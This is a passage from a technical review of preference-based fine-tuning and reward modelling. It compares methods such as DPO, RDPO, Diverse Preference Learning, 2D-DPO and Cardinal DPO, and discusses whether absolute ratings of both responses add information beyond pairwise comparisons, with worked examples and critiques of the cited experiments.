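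For RDPO, the bound depends on the smaller of the DPO error and the error in the rating gaps, so bad ratings should never make RDPO much worse than DPO. But this holds only if the developer sets β₁ to β times the ratio of the rating error to the DPO error, and in practice nobody knows either error. The guarantee also assumes a smaller penalty on drift than β, namely ββ₁/(β + β₁), which is half of β when the two constants are equal.

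### Experiments with good and bad ratings

Viano and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and compared their answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six combinations of model and benchmark and came second or third in the others. When used to train three smaller models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters), it won more than 90% of comparisons against the starting model.

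RDPO's results depended heavily on the amount of trust placed in the ratings. The table shows the results for Zephyr-7B on AlpacaEval with β at 0.1. The standard errors are between 1.1 and 1.5 points.

| β₁ | Margin for a gap of 2 | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 11.7 |
| 1/10 | 2 | 23.4 |
| 1/40 | 8 | 17.8 |
| 1/100 | 20 | 16.0 |
| 1/125 | 25 | 15.2 |

The model scored 15.1% before training. The paper labels the scores as win rates against this starting model, but a model compared with itself should score near 50%, so the opponent was probably GPT-4. Only one of the five settings improved the score by much. The setting closest to plain DPO left the model worse than before training, which suggests that DPO's usual settings may not have suited this model. If so, part of RDPO's advantage comes from a weak baseline.

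ML-RDPO worked best with V at 1/100, where the ratings almost completely determine the result. Assuming the ratings enter the loss unscaled, for a gap of 2 the initial gradient from the ratings is 400 times as large as that from the label, and the loss is lowest when D is about 2.001. At this setting, ML-RDPO is nearly the same as Distilled DPO, an earlier method that fits the rating gap and ignores the label. ML-RDPO did better in the experiments, but Viano and colleagues trained Distilled DPO with a learning rate ten times lower, so the comparison is weak evidence that the labels helped.

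They also tested RDPO with bad ratings by swapping the two scores in 10% or 30% of the pairs. With β₁ at 1/40, the Llama model's win rate fell quickly as swaps increased, but with β₁ at 1/10 it hardly changed. Adding random noise to the ratings gave a similar pattern. However, the best β₁ for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was 0.005, which places far more trust in the same ratings. The theory does not explain why a smaller model should need this.

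None of these experiments tests the argument about good and poor pairs. Both losses use only g, so they treat the 9/7 and 3/1 pairs identically. Viano and colleagues acknowledge this in their conclusion and leave algorithms that make full use of the individual ratings as an open problem. Their results support scoring the gap between the ratings, although their opening argument is about the level of the ratings.

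### A loss that depends on the level

Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025), in *DPL*, use both ratings to decide what kind of training each pair receives. Their method, Diverse Preference Learning, has no reference model, and its loss combines three terms:

L = −α · log π(y⁺ | x) − γ · log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) − η · log(1 − π(y⁻ | x))

The first term trains the model to imitate the preferred response, the second contrasts the two responses, and the third suppresses the dispreferred one. The rewards r⁺ and r⁻ are based on likelihood. One version of the method divides the log-likelihood by length, as SimPO does, and the other uses the log of the odds, π/(1 − π).

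The ratings determine the weights α, γ and η. On UltraFeedback's ten-point scale, a response is "accepted" if it scores at least 7, "partially accepted" if it scores at least 4 but less than 7, and "rejected" if it scores below 4. If both responses are accepted, α is 1 and the other two weights are 0. If both are rejected, η is 1 and the other two are 0. If one is accepted and the other rejected, all three weights are 1.

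The table applies this rule and three others to the 9/7, 3/1 and 9/1 pairs. For DPO and RDPO, it shows the push on the preferred and dispreferred responses at the start of training, with RDPO's margin equal to the gap. The simple rule in the last column follows the argument about good and poor pairs literally, pushing each response in proportion to its rating minus 5.

| Pair | DPO | RDPO | DPL: imitate, contrast, suppress | Rating minus 5 |
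|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9/7 | +0.50, −0.50 | +0.88, −0.88 | 1, 0, 0 | +4, +2 |
| 3/1 | +0.50, −0.50 | +0.88, −0.88 | 0, 0, 1 | −2, −4 |
| 9/1 | +0.50, −0.50 | +1.00, −1.00 | 1, 1, 1 | +4, −4 |

Diverse Preference Learning treats the 9/7 and 3/1 pairs differently, which no rule based only on the gap can do. It trains the model to imitate the 9 without suppressing the 7, and to suppress the 1 without imitating the 3. The argument for scoring both responses would also justify directly raising a good dispreferred response or lowering a poor preferred one, but the method does neither. Because it doesn't train on the comparison within either pair, the model doesn't learn what makes the 9 better than the 7.

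The thresholds create some odd results. A 10/7 pair gets no contrast because both responses are accepted, but a 7/6 pair, with a gap a third as large, gets a contrast weight of 3/4. Nath and colleagues chose the weights partly by intuition because they did not have the resources for a full search.

The suppression term's gradient with respect to the log-probability of the dispreferred response has magnitude p/(1 − p), where p is that response's probability. A long response with a log-probability of −110 has a p of about 10⁻⁴⁸, so the gradient is effectively zero. The term can only matter for long responses if p is some kind of average over tokens.

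Nath and colleagues trained Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and had GPT-4o rate six models' answers to each UltraFeedback test prompt. The odds version won on 21.3% of the prompts and the length-normalised version on 17.7%. KTO, which learns from responses labelled individually as desirable or undesirable, won on 17.1%. ORPO, another method without a reference model, won on 13.3%, and SimPO on 13.2%. On AlpacaEval 2, the odds version scored 16.2% and KTO 14.0%.

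These gains may not come from the ratings. Compared with SimPO, the method adds imitation and suppression terms as well as quality-dependent weights, and Nath and colleagues did not test the same three terms with constant weights. The experiments on summarising Reddit posts are even less informative about absolute scores because that dataset has no ratings. They formed the categories from the annotators' confidence and the number of edits separating the two texts.

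About 17% of the pairs in UltraFeedback have equal ratings, and a method that weights pairs by their rating gap would ignore them. When Nath and colleagues removed these pairs, the win rate against four other methods, as judged by a reward model, fell by an average of about 1.5 points for the odds version and between 3 and 4 points for the other. The pairs therefore seem to contain something useful, although removing them also left less training data.

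### Scoring the parts of both responses

A single rating for a whole response can hide good and bad passages, so 2D-DPO, a method by Li and colleagues, splits both responses into segments at punctuation marks and scores each segment. *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm* (Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPT-4 Turbo rates each segment from 0 to 4 on completeness, clarity, correctness, safety and helpfulness, and how a weighted average of the five ratings becomes the segment's score.

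If one response has eight segments and the other has five, the method uses five from each. It takes the highest-scoring segments of the preferred response and the lowest-scoring segments of the dispreferred one, pairs them up, and adds together a loss for each pair:

L = −Σ log σ( s⁺ · r⁺ − s⁻ · r⁻ )

Here s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores of the two segments, and r⁺ and r⁻ are their implicit rewards.

This design keeps far more information than one rating per response, but the loss uses it strangely. It multiplies the penalty on each dispreferred segment by the segment's score, so a segment that scores 4 gets the largest penalty and a completely wrong segment that scores 0 gets none. The method selects the worst segments of the dispreferred response and then gives the worst of them the smallest weights. To penalise errors in proportion to their seriousness, a developer would first have to reverse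 the scores of the dispreferred segments, for example by using 4 − s⁻.

When s⁺ and s⁻ differ, the loss also has the same problem as HSA-DPO because the constant Z(x) no longer cancels. Scoring both responses does not avoid this problem if each score multiplies only its own response's term.

### Ratings and preferences in one reward model

A reward model can also use scores for both responses. Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators rate both responses in each pair for helpfulness and four other qualities, then give the graded preference described earlier. Annotators could also mark a pair as having no valid response. This identifies pairs whose responses are both too bad to compare, but it does not separate a 3/1 pair from a 9/7 pair if annotators consider the 3 valid.

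Wang and colleagues used these data to compare training on ratings with training on preferences for the same responses. A reward model trained to predict the helpfulness rating scored 93.0 on RewardBench, compared with 92.7 for the weighted Bradley–Terry model. Training on the ratings first and the weighted preferences afterwards gave 93.7, and they conclude that the two kinds of data complement each other. But when the second stage used a margin or ignored the strength of preference, the result was no better than with ratings alone.

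The second stage also has a drawback, because Bradley–Terry training does not keep rewards on the rating scale. The model trained on ratings typically gives scores between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can use it to discard every response below a chosen standard. The final version, which extrapolates the second stage's changes to the weights, ranks responses better and scored 94.1 on RewardBench. But its rewards there ranged from −33.5 to about 2.7, so they no longer show whether a response is good.

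### Why comparisons push the dispreferred score to the bottom

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* examines a reward model that gives each response a probability for every score from 1 to 9. To train it on a pair, developers maximise the probability that the preferred response gets the higher score:

P = Σᵢ p⁺(i) · [p⁻(1) + … + p⁻(i − 1)]

where p⁺(i) is the probability that the preferred response scores i, and p⁻ is the same for the dispreferred response.

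Suppose training moves a small amount of probability, ε, from k + 1 to k in the dispreferred response's score distribution. P then rises by ε · p⁺(k + 1), because the preferred response now also wins when it scores exactly k + 1. This change is never negative, so lowering the dispreferred score never reduces P, and by the same reasoning neither does raising the preferred score. Training therefore pushes the dispreferred score towards 1 and the preferred score towards 9, however good or bad the responses are.

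Suppose the model initially scores two good responses, each as 7, 8 or 9 with equal probability. The preferred one scores higher in three of the nine combinations, so P is 1/3. If the dispreferred response's score drops to 6, P rises to 1. P is also 1 if that score drops to 1, so the objective doesn't keep a good response near its proper score. Once the dispreferred score is below the preferred response's range, the objective pushes it down only weakly, but never pushes it back up.

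Quality labels prevent this by limiting which combinations count. The paper assigns scores of 7–9 to good responses, 4–6 to normal ones and 1–3 to bad ones. For two good responses, P includes only combinations in which both scores are between 7 and 9. If the dispreferred response drops to 6, P is now zero, so its best score for maximizing P is 7. For two bad responses, raising the preferred score above 3 does not help. The 9/7 and 3/1 pairs therefore get different targets, even though their gaps are equal.

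When the labels differ, limiting the combinations also removes the incentive to separate the scores further within their ranges. Every score from 7 to 9 is higher than every score from 1 to 3, so all nine combinations for a good and a bad response count equally. The paper's solution, Region Flooding Tuning, restores the incentive by adding neighbouring combinations to form a triangle. Without this step, accuracy on PPE Correctness, a benchmark built from questions with checkable answers, fell by 1.0 to 2.9 points.

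The labels raised scores on that benchmark by 1.1 to 2.1 points across four sizes of Qwen2.5, but lowered them on RewardBench by 0.2 to 2.4 points. According to the paper, this happened because GPT-4o produced the labels and people could reliably correct them only when an answer could be checked. In role-play, where six human experts assigned the labels, the average score rose by 1.1 points, and by 2.1 when the training data also included general conversations.

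The role-play experiment also allows a rough comparison between using the gap and using the level. Weighting pairs by the gap between their labels raised a Bradley–Terry model's score by 0.7 points on role-play data and 1.6 on the mixed data. Level labels helped the ordinal model slightly more, but the two models use different losses, and the gains differ only a little.

A model trained only to predict the labels good, normal or bad, without comparisons, did worse than the full method. With its predictions averaged into a score, it reached 70.6 across four benchmarks, while the full method reached 73.9 with the same data. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that ratings and comparisons each help.

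### One rating and one comparison

To score both responses, a developer who already has scores for the dispreferred ones can ask how much better the preferred response in each pair is, instead of rating it separately. One score and the true gap between the two determine the other score.

In the earlier example, suppose the invented dog has a severity of 3 and the wrongly coloured umbrella has a severity of 1, for a total of 4. A judge compares the original description with the rewrite and finds that the rewrite corrected only the umbrella, an improvement of 1. The rewrite then still has a severity of 3, so it is not the error-free text that HSA-DPO assumes. But if the original rating missed the dog, the total would be 1 and the rewrite would appear to have no errors, so the mistake in the one absolute score would carry over to both responses.

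The two approaches also differ in precision. Suppose ratings have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, and direct comparisons have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Two ratings then give the gap with an error of about 1.4 points when subtracted, and the level with an error of about 0.7 when averaged. One rating and one comparison give the gap with an error of 0.5 and the level with an error of about 1.0. A rating plus a comparison is therefore better for training that relies mostly on the gap, while two ratings are better for deciding whether both responses are acceptable.

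The gap must be a difference in quality on the same scale as the rating, so HalluVL-DPO's distance in meaning would not work. Strength of preference comes closer but must still be converted to that scale. In Wang and colleagues' data, strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness correlated at 0.90. The difference was one point for 58.0% of slight preferences and three or four points for 93.4% of strong ones.

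A direct comparison can also be more useful than a second rating. As mentioned earlier, there can be a consistent preference between two responses with the same rating. Wang and colleagues also found in early experiments that Bradley–Terry models performed comparatively poorly when trained on preferences derived from rating differences.

### Cost, drifting scales and contradictory ratings

Rating both responses takes more work than choosing between them. With ten segments in each response, 2D-DPO needs 100 scores per pair. But not every pair may need ratings. Viano and colleagues removed the ratings from half of their training data, and ML-RDPO still did better than DPO on Mistral-7B. Region Flooding Tuning can also train on a mix of labelled and unlabelled pairs. Adding general conversations without quality labels to 31,000 labelled role-play examples raised its average score from 65.4 to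 70.2. Most of that gain came from the additional data, since the ordinal model without any quality labels also improved, from 64.3 to 68.1.

A harder problem is that raters may apply different standards, or change them over time. A rater's general strictness cancels out in the gap between the two scores, so it does not affect RDPO, but it does affect methods that use the level of the scores. In Diverse Preference Learning, a rater who marks everything one point lower turns a 9/7 pair into 8/6. This raises the contrast weight from 0 to 3/4, and training pushes down a good response that it would otherwise have left alone. A rater who is two points too generous turns 3/1 into 5/3, and the model imitates a wrong explanation with a weight of 3/4.

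Broad categories reduce this problem, since small errors change a label only near a boundary. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports that a different division of the scale, with bad at 0–3, normal at 4–5 and good at 6–9, changed the average score by only 0.1 points. But that comparison doesn't test for drift, because it changes the scores assigned to each label and keeps the labeling standards the same.

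Shashidhar and colleagues found that 2D-DPO is sensitive to errors in its segment scores. To address this, they train with deliberately worsened scores, subtracting a random amount between 0 and 1 from each preferred segment's score and adding the same amount to the dispreferred segment's. This prepares the model for errors that narrow the gap between the two responses' scores. It does not address a rater who scores both responses too high. In 2D-DPO, that error amounts to adding a plain DPO term, which strengthens the push on every pair.

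Ratings can also contradict the preference label, as when a judge prefers a response rated 4 to one rated 6. In RDPO, the label always determines the direction of the push, and the ratings affect only its size. If the margin equals the rating gap, swapping the scores of a pair rated 9 and 1 changes the margin from 8 to −8 and reduces the initial push from almost 1 to 0.0003, which effectively removes the pair from training. In ML-RDPO, the same swap sets a target of about −8 for D, which trains the model to favour the wrong response.

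The ordinal reward model's developers removed contradictory pairs before training and report that these made up less than 0.1% of their data. The figure is this low partly because there are only three labels. If a response rated 4 is preferred to one rated 6, both count as normal and the pair passes the filter. Nath and colleagues avoid contradictions on UltraFeedback by using the ratings to decide which response is preferred. This guarantees consistency, but it means the preference label no longer provides an independent check on the ratings.

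## What comparisons alone can reveal about quality

Comparing responses to the same prompt, however many times, cannot guarantee that a reward model will learn their absolute quality, such as scoring an excellent answer 9 and a useless one 3. More comparisons are therefore not a guaranteed substitute for absolute scores, which cost extra to collect. But trained models often learn absolute quality better than the comparisons guarantee, and some kinds of comparison carry more information than a plain preference label.

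### Why no number of pairs fixes the prompt offset

Let r be any reward function, and let c(x) be any number that depends only on the prompt. Define a second reward function as r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For any two responses to the same prompt,

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The Bradley–Terry probability, the loss and the ranking of the two responses depend only on this difference, so they are the same for r and r′. This holds for any number of pairs, so more data of the same kind cannot distinguish r from r′.

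A regression loss on ratings does penalise the offset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, split the mean squared error for the n responses to one prompt into two parts:

(1/n) Σ (rᵢ − hᵢ)² = (1/n) Σ (eᵢ − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)²

Here rᵢ is a response's reward, hᵢ is its rating, eᵢ = rᵢ − hᵢ is the error, and a bar marks the average over the prompt's responses. Adding c to every reward does not change the first part but changes the second to (r̄ + c − h̄)², which is smallest when c = h̄ − r̄. Training on ratings therefore moves each prompt's average reward towards its average rating.

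Suppose the best answer to one prompt is excellent and the best answer to another is useless:

| Response | Rating | Reward r | Reward r′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt, better answer | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| First prompt, worse answer | 7 | 7 | −2 |
| Second prompt, better answer | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Second prompt, worse answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Bradley–Terry loss is 0.13 per pair for both reward functions, but the mean squared error is 0 for r and 40.5 for r′. Both functions rank the same answer highest for each prompt. However, a developer who keeps the two highest-scoring answers of the four would keep the 9 and the 7 under r, but the 3 and the 1 under r′.

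*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), describes the general condition using a graph with a point for each item and a line for each comparison. Comparisons can determine all the scores up to one shared constant only if the lines connect all the points. In ordinary preference data, no line joins responses to different prompts, so a dataset with 10,000 prompts leaves at least 10,000 constants undetermined. Comparisons across prompts could reduce these to one, but no number of additional comparisons could determine the last constant. Comparisons alone therefore cannot show whether even the best response in the dataset is good.

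Single comparisons don't determine the size of a gap either. Fang and colleagues explain that an item that wins all its comparisons has no finite best-fitting score, because raising its score always improves the fit. Most preference datasets compare each pair once, so every preferred response has won all its comparisons. If each response had its own free score, the fitted gap would grow without limit for a 9/7 pair as well as for a 9/1 pair.

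DPO's implicit rewards are more constrained than a reward model's scores, but they still don't measure how good a response is in absolute terms. The trained model's probabilities must sum to one for each prompt, so it cannot raise the implicit rewards of all possible responses together. This constraint is the same whether the available responses are excellent or useless. It also doesn't prevent the likelihood underdetermination described earlier, in which both labelled responses become less likely and unlabelled ones become more likely.

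### Choosing responses from different prompts

The offset does no harm when a developer picks the best of several answers to one prompt. It can do harm when the developer filters a dataset, because the answers then compete across prompts. Most tests of reward models compare answers only within a prompt, so Modrzejewski and Radzikowski propose a test of the second task, called Poolwise:

1. Collect responses to many prompts, along with human ratings or other quality labels that the reward model does not see.
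2. Score every response and keep a fixed share with the highest scores, usually 30%.
3. Report the average quality of the responses kept and, separately, how often the model picks the better response within a prompt.

They first trained small Qwen3 models on HelpSteer, a dataset with four responses per prompt and helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. One version used the full squared error, a second used the same loss but shuffled the average ratings between prompts, and a third dropped the (r̄ − h̄)² term. For a pair of responses, this leaves a quarter of the squared difference between the reward gap and the rating gap, so the third version learns only from gaps. The table gives results on 1,123 new prompts, averaged over five training runs.

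| Model size | Average rating used for each prompt | Mean rating of responses kept | Accuracy within prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Correct | 3.345 | 75.3 |
| 1.7 billion | Shuffled | 3.234 | 74.7 |
| 1.7 billion | None | 3.226 | 76.1 |
| 0.6 billion | Correct | 3.297 | 73.4 |
| 0.6 billion | Shuffled | 3.175 | 73.7 |
| 0.6 billion | None | 3.202 | 74.2 |

Random selection would give 2.850 and perfect selection 3.808. Models trained with the correct averages selected better data in all five runs at both sizes, although models trained without averages ranked responses within a prompt slightly better. These results count against the claim that a model with better within-prompt accuracy will also select better data across prompts. The benefit of the averages is a modest 0.12 points at the larger size, where the model trained without them already beats random selection by 0.38.

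A second experiment included Bradley–Terry training and used the larger model with pairs from HelpSteer2, a later dataset. In the pooled task, the responses kept had a mean rating of 3.222 after training on full ratings, 3.162 after training on gaps and 3.042 after Bradley–Terry training, compared with 2.827 for random selection. Adding the rating gap to the Bradley–Terry loss as a margin, which gives no information about the level, raised its result only to 3.072. In picking the best of four answers to one prompt, full ratings beat Bradley–Terry by just 0.016 points, which could be chance. Most of the 0.180-point difference in the pooled task therefore seems to come from how scores compare between prompts. However, the two methods used separately tuned training settings, so the loss was not the only difference.

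### What the scores of existing reward models contain

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested six published reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared selection by raw scores with selection after "reference centering". For each prompt, they had two small language models write twelve separate responses, then subtracted these responses' average reward score from each candidate's score. This does not change how candidates rank within a prompt. The table shows the results on 378 HelpSteer prompts, where random selection gives a mean rating of 2.83.

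| Reward model | Training data | Mean rating of responses kept, raw scores | Change after centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Comparisons | 3.27 | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Comparisons | 3.24 | −0.26 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Comparisons | 3.20 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM-8B | Ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 |
| URM-8B | Ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 |

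Removing the offsets from the first three models made selection worse, by at least as much as it did for the models trained on ratings. If the offsets were arbitrary, removing them should have improved selection. The raw scores of the models trained on comparisons were also nearly as good for selection as those of the models trained on ratings. So the prompt-offset proof does not justify the stronger claim people sometimes draw from it, that scores learned from comparisons mean nothing across prompts.

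Centering caused losses beyond HelpSteer as well. It lowered the share of selected responses that followed precise instructions by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models, and it reduced the key content in selected news summaries for five of the six. It also worsened selection by two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, which rated responses directly.

But the raw scores also contain differences between prompts that don't reflect quality. On HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six reward models' scores, but almost none of the variation in human ratings. The models generally gave lower scores to responses to longer prompts, although people rated them about the same as responses to shorter ones.

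A given raw score also does not mark a fixed standard. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30% of responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% in HelpSteer2. Some of that increase may come from better responses in HelpSteer2.

Better selection has not yet led to a better language model in this work. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran DPO on data filtered by raw scores and on data filtered by centered scores, and both resulting models won only 50% to 51% of comparisons against the starting model. Training had so little effect that these results provide little evidence about which filter is better.

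### How shared parameters carry the level between prompts

The proof allows each prompt to have its own offset, but a neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one pair can change the scores of another. Suppose quality depends only on whether an answer is clear, which adds 2 points, and whether it contains a factual error, which subtracts 6. If a clear, correct answer has a quality of 9, an unclear correct one has 7, a clear wrong one 3 and an unclear wrong one 1.

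A model learns nothing about factual errors from the 3/1 pair because both answers contain one. But the 9/7 pair shows that clarity adds 2 points, and the 9/1 pair shows that clarity and correctness together add 8. A model that adds up features can infer that an error subtracts 6 points and score both answers in the 3/1 pair 6 points below the corresponding answers in the 9/7 pair, although the data contain no comparison between the two prompts. This assumes that training recovers the sizes of the gaps as well as their direction.

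This reasoning fails for features of the prompt alone. If the model can also add or subtract points for the prompt's length, the adjustment is the same for both responses in every pair, so comparisons can't correct it. This may partly explain why longer prompts lowered the scores in the Poolwise experiments.

Sun and Shen give a more general result for networks that score numerical representations of a prompt and response. If the true reward is a sufficiently smooth function of these representations, a Bradley–Terry model with enough comparisons recovers it up to an additive constant, even if each response appears in only one comparison. But the theorem only bounds the error in reward differences for pairs like those the raters compared. If raters only compare responses to the same prompt, it gives no guarantee about reward differences between responses to different prompts.

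Sun and Shen therefore also consider asking raters to compare responses to different prompts. They prove that, under certain assumptions, these comparisons should be easier to get right than comparisons within a prompt. The average quality of responses differs between prompts, so two responses to different prompts are typically further apart in quality than two responses to the same prompt. In an example with normally distributed quality, raters label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If average quality varies between prompts as much as individual responses vary within one, they label 72.5% of different-prompt pairs correctly.

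Comparisons across prompts connect the graph, which reduces the offset problem to one unknown constant. One reliable rating could then determine that constant if the scores and ratings use the same units. However, the proof that accuracy rises assumes that the difficulty of a comparison depends only on the difference in quality. Comparing a poem with an explanation of a tax rule may be harder than comparing two poems, even if the gap in quality is larger.

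### Fixing the scale without information about quality

Another remedy changes the loss and needs no new data. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, train reward models on web pages about mathematics. They split passages in two and teach the model to prefer a passage's real continuation to continuations taken from other passages. To stop the scores from drifting, they add a "score-centering" penalty proportional to the squares of the rewards. For one pair it is

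r(x, y⁺)² + r(x, y⁻)² = 2m² + d²/2

where m is the average of the two rewards and d is the difference between them. The Bradley–Terry loss does not depend on m, so the total is lowest when m is zero. The penalty therefore removes the freedom in the offset.

The penalty pulls every prompt's average reward towards zero. If the model could set the rewards for each prompt freely, the 9/7 and 3/1 pairs would both average zero, and the excellent and useless answers could get the same reward. The penalty shows that comparisons can be enough to train a model with a stable scale, but not that positions on this scale represent quality.

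Fan and colleagues tested the penalty with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters. The average gain on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, was 7.7 points with the penalty and 6.4 without it. The penalty also helped when the reward model chose among several solutions to a school maths problem. Without it, accuracy eventually fell as the number of candidates grew, ending below that of random choice.

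Both tests compare responses to the same prompt, so fixing the offset cannot explain the gains directly. The d² term is a more likely cause because it discourages extreme differences in reward. Fan and colleagues similarly suggest that the penalty prevents a few bad solutions from getting very high scores.

### Trade-offs between prompts

A preference label also leaves out the size of the gap, and Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that this can make it impossible to choose the right model. They assume the following:

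- There are finitely many prompts and responses, and the developer has consistent preferences between whole models. Formally, the preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and independent. This means that a model's value is the sum of the expected rewards of its responses to all prompts.
- The data record which of two responses to a prompt is better, without errors, but not by how much.
- Training has to choose from a limited set of models, which may not include one that gives the best response to every prompt.

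Suppose only two models are available. Model A answers a medical question better, and model B writes a better essay. The table shows how two developers might value the responses.

| Prompt | Developer 1: model A | Developer 1: model B | Developer 2: model A | Developer 2: model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Essay | 7 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 16 | 10 | 10 | 16 |

Both developers prefer A's answer about medicine and B's essay, so they produce identical preference labels. Any training method that uses only these labels will produce the same model for both, which is the wrong model for one of them. More labels of this kind do not help because the two developers would agree on all of them.

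The result shows that preference labels, however many, do not always identify the best model, but it does not show that developers need absolute scores. If developer 1 added 5 points to both answers about medicine, the totals would become 21 and 15, and model A would still lead by 6. Whitfill and Slocum prove that adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt never changes which model is best. The gaps between rewards are therefore enough to identify the best model, provided that a point means the same thing for every prompt.

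The assumption of error-free labels also matters, because if raters followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly and many of them judged each pair, the share who chose the better response would reveal how much better it was. Whitfill and Slocum reply that most datasets contain only one judgement per pair, and that agreement is a poor measure of importance. Almost everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake or without dangerous medical advice, but removing the dangerous advice matters far more.

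### Asking what an improvement is worth

To measure gaps in quality, Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers for the most they would hypothetically pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Five labellers provided more than 25,000 judgements, and they reported that naming an amount made each one take only 6% to 10% longer. The training method, Cardinal DPO, minimises (D − w)², where D is the difference in implicit reward and w is the stated amount.

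The most direct experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so labellers could judge each model as a whole. Cardinal DPO favoured the labeller's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, Cardinal DPO favoured the preferred model 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%. Plain labels were therefore enough in most cases, though they cannot be enough in all. Whitfill and Slocum expanded this version of the experiment after several pilots because its results looked promising, so the difference between the methods may be somewhat exaggerated.

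Whitfill and Slocum also trained Mistral-7B on the payment data. Cardinal DPO and DPO ranked about the same share of new pairs correctly, 51.6% and 51.1%. When each pair was weighted by the stated payment, the scores were 56.7% and 52.8%. DPO did better on differences of style, 66.7% to 55.6%. This pattern is what one would expect if knowing the size of the gaps directs training towards important improvements. However, the overall accuracy is close to chance, and they report no standard errors for these results.

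### Ranking comparisons by strength

Raters may find it hard to put a number on a gap. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use only the order of the gaps, which they infer from signals such as how quickly a person chose or how many raters agreed. The method has four steps:

1. Group comparisons for which the signal should have a similar meaning, for example all those by one rater.
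2. Sort each group from the strongest preference to the weakest.
3. Add an artificial comparison with a gap of zero at the bottom.
4. Train the reward model to make its predicted gaps follow this order.

The last step uses the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry to rankings. It gives a ranking with gaps s₁, s₂, …, sₖ, where the last is the artificial zero, the probability

P = Πⱼ exp(sⱼ) / [exp(sⱼ) + exp(sⱼ₊₁) + … + exp(sₖ)]

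Suppose a rater strongly prefers one response in the first pair and slightly prefers one in the second. If the model predicts score gaps of 2 and 1, the probability of the observed ranking of the pairs by preference strength is 0.49. If it predicts 1 and 2, the probability is 0.22. Bradley–Terry gives the two preference labels a combined probability of 0.64 in both cases, so it does not favour the prediction that gives the stronger preference the larger gap. With only one comparison in a group, the ranking method and Bradley–Terry have the same loss.

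Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair. Using agreement between raters improved the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points over Bradley–Terry training. Ranking by whether a rater had called the preference slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response time performed poorly, perhaps because raters also had to answer other questions about each pair.

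ResponseRank is thus evidence against the claim that comparisons can reveal only which response is better. However, its best signal was expensive because it required four judgements per pair. Agreement also has the weakness that Whitfill and Slocum describe, since four people may all prefer the answer without the spelling mistake even if the difference in quality is small. The loss still does not determine the prompt offset, because it uses only differences between responses to the same prompt.

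### When comparisons reveal more than labels

Judging each response separately as only "good" or "bad" can provide less information than comparing responses, as Jourdan and Flammarion (2026) show in *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities*. They study the simple statistical problem of estimating an unknown parameter of a distribution from samples. A sample counts as good if its likelihood under the true distribution is above a threshold, and a comparison shows which of two samples is more likely.

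For a bell curve with a known width and an unknown centre, if the threshold is higher than the curve's peak, every sample is bad and the labels add no information. Comparisons still help because the likelier sample is the one closer to the centre. If the samples are at 1 and 4 and the first is likelier, the centre must be below 2.5. Jourdan and Flammarion also give a case in which both labels occur but provide no information beyond the samples.

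Under an exponential distribution, the smaller of two samples is always likelier, whatever the rate, so comparisons reveal nothing about the rate. Labels that mark whether each sample's likelihood is above a threshold are informative, because the value at which the likelihood crosses the threshold depends on the rate. With a threshold of 1, the crossing is at about 0.35 for rates of both 2 and 4, but the typical value of the samples shows which rate is correct.

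When labels or comparisons help, they can make the estimation error shrink in proportion to 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. This faster rate requires error-free judgements, and human ratings contain errors.

For preference data, the bell-curve case resembles a prompt whose responses a rater marks as all good or all bad. The labels then don't show which response is better, but a comparison does. The result does not extend to exact scores on a fine scale, since subtracting one score from another shows both which response is better and by how much. It therefore shows that absolute judgements are not always more informative than comparisons, though precise ones may be.

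Good and bad labels can still be useful when the rater's threshold for "good" is unknown. Jourdan and Flammarion pair every good sample with every bad one and treat the good one as preferred, so 60 good and 40 bad samples yield 2,400 comparisons. The unknown threshold cancels out, and for the bell curve the error still shrinks almost as fast as 1/n. For the exponential distribution, these comparisons again add nothing, because the information was in the threshold.

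## Whether the quality level of a pair changes the trained model

Measuring the quality level of a pair is only worthwhile if the level affects training. DPO's loss doesn't use it, but training on two good answers may still affect the model differently from training on two bad ones. Several experiments since 2025 vary the quality of the training pairs and keep the loss fixed. They test whether developers should choose pairs by level, not whether a loss that uses scores, like those of HSA-DPO or RDPO, beats one that doesn't.

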